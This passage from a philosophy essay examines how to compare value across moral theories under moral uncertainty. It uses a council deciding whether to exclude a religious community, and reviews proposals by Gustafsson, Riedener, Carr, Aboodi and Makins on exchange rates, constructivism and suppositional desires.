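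However, the council must then keep to the bargain. Once the new argument appears, the favoured theory's representative would do better by reopening negotiations, and if the council allows this, it is back to 3.64. If the council refuses, it gives special authority to the moment when the representatives agreed. Bargaining over whole plans is therefore a form of resolute choice, and Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice apply to it too.

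### An arbitrary rate is still a rate

Gustafsson tentatively favours maximising expected choiceworthiness, even though he thinks the exchange rate may be arbitrary. As long as the rate stays the same, the rule never selects a plan that is worse on every theory, and it doesn't depend on unavailable options.

He doubts that anyone can find a rate that isn't arbitrary. He points out that even on the universal scale MacAskill and colleagues propose, the usual arguments for utilitarianism do not favour any particular degree of amplification, and he finds it hard to imagine an argument that would. He also doubts that the rate can be derived from a person's own coherent preferences, since many different sets of preferences would be coherent. He leaves open the possibility that rationality requires us to be certain of one moral theory, but says this doesn't tell an uncertain person which one.

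The argument gives the council a strong reason to have a cost ratio and use it consistently, but does little to determine what the ratio should be. In the table of plans, the council could consistently use a rate of 100, which always protects the community from full exclusion, or a rate of 0.01, which never includes it in full.

### When credences depend on the context

A fixed exchange rate protects the council only if it changes its credences because it has learned something. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose changing credences for another reason. They treat a theory's credence as a proxy for the share of people who support it, and argue that the credence should count for less where the theory is hard to apply. For example, a robot with little time or computing power might predict consequences badly, so it should give less weight to utilitarianism. Rules made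 for familiar situations might likewise deserve less weight in unfamiliar ones.

In this model, each option can have its own set of credences, called a credence profile. A contextual feature is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that represents how suitable a theory is for judging a particular option. One way to adjust the credences is to multiply each theory's original credence by its contextual features. Another is to take the smallest of these numbers for each theory. In both cases, the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

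They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness with either adjustment can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or a patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, has an initial credence of 0.6 and assigns the left room a value of 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences, has an initial credence of 0.4 and assigns the left room 4 and the right room 3. Both theories therefore rank the left room higher.

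The robot's calculations are unreliable, so three of the four evaluations have a contextual feature of 0.1. The fourth, two-level utilitarianism's evaluation of the right room, has a feature of 1 because it rests on a simple rule to save lives. For the left room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the expected value is 2.2. For the right room, the credences become 0.13 and 0.87, and the expected value is 2.61, so the robot chooses the right room even though both theories rank it lower.

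Szabo and Modgil argue that this is a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower one overall, largely because women tended to apply to departments that admitted few people. But this example seems to support the Pareto principle. To find out whether departments treated women worse, we should look at the rates within departments, since the overall rate also reflects where people applied. Similarly, the left room does better within every theory, and the total favours the right room only because the two rooms have different weights.

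The result also depends on where each theory's scale has its zero. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's values, the difference between them stays the same, but the left room now has an expected value of 4 and the right room 3. With one set of credences for all options, adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. Separate credences for each option therefore require a common zero as well as a common unit.

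Szabo and Modgil vary credences between options in a single decision. A council that varied them between hearings would face a related problem. Suppose both of Gustafsson's hearings take place and everyone agrees that k is 1. The council has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, but it raises T1's weight to 0.8 in the first hearing and T2's to 0.8 in the second because it thinks the favored theory suits the subject better. It then includes one community and excludes the other, since each choice has an expected value of 4.2, compared with 4 for Restrict. Together, the two decisions are worth 6 on each theory, whereas choosing Restrict twice would have been worth 8.

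If the council had reached 0.8 by learning something, the same choices would have been reasonable. Whichever theory was true would then be favoured 80% of the time, and following the favoured theory would be worth 4.2 on average, which is more than 4. But a contextual adjustment carries no information about which theory is true. If the council can't predict how the priests' schooling will affect children, it should change the value T2 gives to including the priests and keep its credence in T2 the same.

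## Taking the scale from the decision-maker's own attitudes, 2019 to 2026

Gustafsson's argument gives the council a reason to keep to one exchange rate, but neither T1 nor T2 provides that rate. Some philosophers therefore base it on the decision-maker's own attitudes. In 2019, Stefan Riedener proposed that comparisons between theories depend on facts about morally uncertain people. On his view, the comparisons result from an ideal deliberation in which someone follows certain norms for forming beliefs and works out what she ought to do given her uncertainty.

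Suppose a woman is unsure whether to create a happy new person or help an existing one. She divides her credence between total utilitarianism, which favours the first, and a theory that favours the second. After ideal deliberation, she concludes that she ought to create the new person only if her credence in total utilitarianism is above 0.25. This means the difference in value between the two acts is three times as large on total utilitarianism as on the other theory, because she would switch at odds of one to three. Constructivists like Riedener hold that there is no further fact this comparison has to match.

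Jacob Ross had already suggested inferring comparisons from judgements about what an uncertain person should do. Riedener adds an account of how to reach those judgements and a theorem about when they determine a rate.

### From preferences to an exchange rate

The theorem assumes that every theory in which the person has credence satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that her own ranking of the options, given her uncertainty, satisfies them too. In one common version, the axioms are:

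- Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If A is better than B, a gamble with some chance of A is better than the same gamble with B in A's place.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The theorem also needs a Pareto condition. If every theory ranks one option at least as high as another, the person must do so too, and if at least one theory also ranks it higher, she must rank it higher. When all these conditions hold, she ranks options as though she were maximising expected choiceworthiness at some exchange rate. In a 2024 review of Riedener's 2021 book *Uncertain Values*, Gustafsson describes the book's main goal as an axiomatic argument for maximising expected value.

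The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem with theories in place of people, so it has the same difficulty separating the weights from the credences. Riedener uses state-dependent utility theory, which covers cases where an outcome's value depends on the state of the world, as an umbrella's value depends on the weather. Here the state is which moral theory is true. If the council knows its credences, it can work out the exchange rate from its preferences.

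Suppose the council finds Restrict and Exclude equally good when its credence in T2 is 0.8. The odds p/(1 − p) are then 4. Since Restrict gives way to Exclude at odds of 2.5k,

2.5k = 4, so k = 1.6.

With only Include and Exclude available, the cost ratio r is also 1.6 and the exclusion threshold is 0.62.

The council can check this rate against its other judgements. At a rate of 1.6, it should be indifferent between Include and Restrict when p is 0.5. If it would instead switch at 0.3, the rate would be 0.69, and the council has to revise one of the two judgements. This check assumes that a change in credence does not change the rate, which does not follow from axioms about the council's ranking at a single credence. The council's judgements also need to be fairly precise. If it can say only that it would switch from Restrict to Exclude somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, its rate could be anywhere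 from 0.93 to 3.6, and its threshold with two options anywhere from 0.48 to 0.78.

### Discovering a rate or recording one

The theorem's conditions rule out two versions of My Favourite Theory. The first treats two options as equal whenever the favourite theory does, which violates the Pareto condition when another theory ranks one of them higher. The second uses another theory to break ties. This satisfies the Pareto condition but violates the last axiom, because any chance of something better on the favourite theory, however small, would outweigh any difference on the other theory.

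However, the conditions allow any positive exchange rate. If the council picks a rate of 0.001 or 1,000 and ranks its options by expected choiceworthiness, its ranking satisfies every condition. The council therefore learns the size of k only from its indifference at 0.8. If it arrived at that judgement by asking how bad a wrongful exclusion is compared with a wrongful inclusion, the calculation only returns the ratio it started with.

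The calculation is more useful if the council reached the judgement in some other way. It then puts a number on a commitment that the council may not have known it had, and the council can use a confident judgement about one case to help it decide a harder one. But the calculation still only records the commitment and gives no evidence that it is correct.

Constructivism goes further than the theorem by making the rate depend on what the council would think after ideal deliberation. The council can therefore be wrong about its rate, since its present indifference might not survive further thought. This partly answers MacAskill and colleagues' objection to Ross that such accounts get the explanation the wrong way round. If there is no fact about how the stakes compare before the council deliberates, the council cannot be expected to consult it first. But the members still need something to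 guide their deliberation, and coherence alone will not determine whether the rate should be 0.001 or 1,000.

One possible guide is conservatism, the norm that people should revise their beliefs as little as possible. Riedener tentatively suggests that something like it applies to moral beliefs because people may have a fallible ability to detect moral facts, which would make their moral beliefs evidence. Suppose a council member firmly believes that nobody should fully exclude a people unless its values are more likely unacceptable than not. To keep this belief in a choice between Include and Exclude, she needs a rate of at least 1. This narrows the range of rates only for people who share her belief.

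### Values without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr argued in "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020) that someone can maximise expected value without comparing theories, because their credences can be about how valuable each option is, whatever the correct account of value turns out to be, rather than about theories. Philosophers call this a de dicto description of value, similar to the description a diner uses when ordering the dish of the day without knowing what it is.

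*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, which favours a generalisation of Carr's approach, writes the expected value of an act a as

E(a) = Σ cr(u(a) = λ) × λ,

where u(a) is the act's true choiceworthiness, λ is a value it might have, and cr is the person's credence that it has that value. Suppose the council has a credence of 0.3 that including the community is 16 units better than excluding it, and a credence of 0.7 that it is 10 units worse. The expected difference is 0.3 × 16 − 0.7 × 10, or −2.2, so the council should exclude the community.

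No theory appears in this calculation, but 16 and 10 are in the same unit, so the council has already adopted a cost ratio of 1.6. If it got the first figure from T1 and the second from T2, it must have converted one of them. Carr's approach avoids the conversion only if the council can form its credences on one scale from the start.

*Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) presents a case where this seems impossible. Extani is unsure whether he may eat fish because he is unsure whether to adopt the theory of W. D. Ross (not Jacob Ross) or that of Peter Singer. Aboodi then supposes that Extani stops thinking about theories and finds a blog where Singer recommends maximising the expected value of one function, and an old manuscript where Ross recommends maximising that of another. Extani can now divide his credence between the two functions, but he has no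 reason to think their units are the same size. He still needs an exchange rate, and Aboodi knows of no published way to justify one.

Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. It seems to her that animal suffering hardly matters compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this intuition is speciesist. She first assumes that the intuition is right, and gives eating the fish a value of 1, avoiding it −1, and a neutral act 0. She then assumes that the intuition is wrong and assigns values using the same unit. Avoiding the fish is still −1, because the frustration of missing a meal she craves is equally bad either way, but eating it is now −6. If she gives each assumption equal credence, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid the fish.

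Inti loses 2 units if she wrongly avoids the fish and 5 if she wrongly eats it, a ratio of 0.4. She should avoid the fish once her credence that the intuition is wrong exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. She doesn't need to be sure of the −6 either, because with equal credences, avoiding the fish is better as long as the value of eating it is below −3 on the second assumption.

Inti can justify this comparison because she built both hypotheses herself, using one unit. Aboodi points out that calling them theories would make no difference, so the absence of theories isn't what helps her. He suspects that Carr's method works only for people who could also have justified comparing theories directly. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who sees an inherent problem with Inti keeping the same unit in mind when she changes assumptions.

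A single council member who is drawn to both religious freedom and children's independence could be in Inti's position. She might ask how much the adults' freedom matters if children's independence matters too, and express both answers in one unit. A council that took T1 from one school of thought and T2 from another is in Extani's position. Aboodi says this difficulty is typical when people are uncertain because they trust different experts or disagree with their peers, and disagreement is the usual reason for having a council.

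Another response is to let the values be imprecise. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* represents an option's value by a range, much as Chile's latitude might be given as 17 to 56 degrees south. When theories are completely incomparable, the decision rules that still work are extremely permissive. They generally prohibit an option only if another is at least as good on every theory and better on some. Under these rules, the council could include, restrict or exclude the community, but it could not punish the community's adherents.

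The paper suggests that when this seems too permissive, the theories probably contain more information than we supposed. Its example is a theory that gives only a ranking of three acts: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. Such a theory could not imply that bombing the school is much worse than withholding a dollar, and according to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could rationally give it any credence. This is a good reason to expect theories to distinguish small wrongs from large ones, but it does not determine how a large wrong on T1 compares with a large wrong on T2.

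### Desires on a supposition

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes that a decision-maker ask how much she desires each option, supposing a given moral theory is true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. She then chooses the option with the highest expected desirability. Her desires may reflect self-interest and other concerns as well as morality.

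Makins thinks this approach also works for theories that do not assign values. The Ten Commandments do not rank acts, but someone deciding whether to tell a friend the painful truth about his singing can suppose that lying is absolutely forbidden and consider how much she would then want to be honest. Riedener's theorem, by contrast, applies only if every theory has a ranking that satisfies the axioms.

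According to Makins, the comparison problem disappears because all the numbers now measure the same thing, the strength of one person's desires. The decision-maker only has to compare how strongly she would want one thing on one supposition with how strongly she would want another thing on a different supposition. She doesn't have to convert units of welfare into units of rights, or decide whether moral value is comparable across theories.

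The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that even this comparison is confused, because a supposition is the standpoint from which someone evaluates options and not part of what she evaluates. Makins replies that we have no trouble comparing beliefs across suppositions. For example, we can sensibly ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

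The analogy with belief is weaker than it looks. Two conditional probabilities share a unit because all probabilities lie on a scale from 0 to 1, but preferences between gambles within each supposition don't fix a common unit for desire. We could compare a person's desires by asking at what credence she would switch from one option to another, but that is the same method that gave k = 1.6. Makins treats desire as a real mental quantity, not merely a summary of choices, so he can say that the switch reveals how strong her desires already were. If he is right, the council member has an exchange rate before anyone asks her to choose.

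Makins responds to fanaticism, which he calls swamping when the stakes are finite, by arguing that a person need not care about a theory's stakes as much as they matter according to that theory. He describes a lottery winner who has a credence of 0.4 in a utilitarian theory and 0.6 in a theory that favours her family. Giving her winnings to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 on the first theory and 40 on the second, while giving them to her family is worth 10 and 60 respectively. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is therefore 424, compared with 40 for giving to her family.

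Suppose, though, that she would desire the two gifts only at 30 and 10 if the utilitarian theory were true, and that her desires under the second theory match that theory's values. The charity's total is now 36 and the family's is still 40, so she should give the money to her family. As much is at stake under the utilitarian theory as before, but she would be less moved by it.

Swamping is still possible on this approach, but not inevitable. Makins accepts that someone with extreme desires on one supposition may let a very unlikely theory determine her decision, and he thinks her decisions should reflect those desires if she really has them. Swamping also returns for anyone who accepts that moral judgements necessarily provide overriding motivation, but Makins replies that such people have little reason to object to it.

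The difficulty for the council is that the resulting ratio can reflect its members' self-interest as well as their moral views. Suppose they regard a wrongful exclusion and a wrongful inclusion as equally bad morally, at 10 units each, but would receive the community's resources if they excluded it. They value this gain at 6 units whichever theory is true. Their loss from a wrongful exclusion is then 4 units, and their loss from a wrongful inclusion, which forgoes the gain, is 16. The cost ratio falls from 1 to 0.25, and the exclusion threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

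Makins would not call the council irrational, because instrumental rationality concerns how well people pursue their aims and doesn't require any particular degree of moral commitment. He accepts that we can still criticise people's desires on moral grounds. But the council wanted to know when exclusion is justified given the stakes, and it can't learn that from a threshold that falls when its members stand to profit.

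The council could ask its members to set aside self-interest and report only what they would want if they cared about nothing but acting rightly. When they supposed a theory to be true, their desires would then follow that theory's values. To compare their desires under different theories, they would have to either rely on how strongly they happen to feel or judge how the stakes compare. Judging the stakes brings back the original problem of comparing value across theories.

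### When several people decide

Two careful people can reach different exchange rates by any of these methods without making a logical or factual mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben, the two members of a council, both have a credence of 0.6 in T2. Ana's judgements give a rate of 1.6, so she prefers Restrict until p reaches 0.8. Ben's give a rate of 0.2, so he already prefers Exclude when p is 0.33. At that value, Ana would restrict the community's share and Ben would exclude it, even though they agree about what each theory implies and how likely it is.

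They might try adding up their expected values. The result depends on whether they use T2's unit or T1's:

| | Include | Restrict | Exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, in T2's units | 6.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben, in T2's units | 0.8 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Total | 7.2 | 13.2 | 12 |
| Ana, in T1's units | 4 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Ben, in T1's units | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 31 | 33.75 |

Restrict wins in T2's units and Exclude wins in T1's. Changing the unit doesn't affect either person's preferences, but it multiplies Ben's numbers by 5 and divides Ana's by 1.6, so Ben counts eight times as much relative to Ana as before. To decide which total to use, they would have to know how much Ana's preferences matter compared with Ben's. This is the same problem as Alice's coffee and Bob's beer, which the council had hoped to avoid.

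They could instead take the geometric mean of their rates, which is 0.57 whichever unit they use. Exclude then becomes best at p = 0.59, so they would narrowly exclude the community. This treats both members alike and may be a fair way to settle the matter, but neither believes 0.57 is the right rate.

A constructivist could reply that Ana and Ben have not finished deliberating. Suppose they both firmly believe that, with all three options available, Exclude would be worse than Restrict at p = 0.4 and better at p = 0.9. Any rate that fits both judgements lies between 0.27 and 3.6. Ben would have to give up his rate of 0.2, but he could move to 0.27 and still favour Exclude at p = 0.6. Shared judgements therefore narrow the range of rates but may not end the disagreement. Conservatism may even preserve it, since people who start with different moral beliefs and change them as little as possible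 will often end with different ones.

Defenders of the other proposals can accept that the rates differ. Aboodi holds that a person's comparisons depend on her evidence, including her intuitions, so people with different intuitions could both be justified. On Makins's account, Ana and Ben want different things, and instrumental rationality doesn't require them to agree. These replies are reasonable for someone deciding how to live, because her own rate is enough to guide her, but Ana and Ben have to make one decision together using two different rates.

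The community's adherents would probably regard their own exclusion as far worse than Ana or Ben does. If they have no seat on the council, the ratio depends entirely on outsiders' attitudes. Giving them a seat would make the procedure fairer, but it would also give them some of the influence that the council is still deciding whether to grant.
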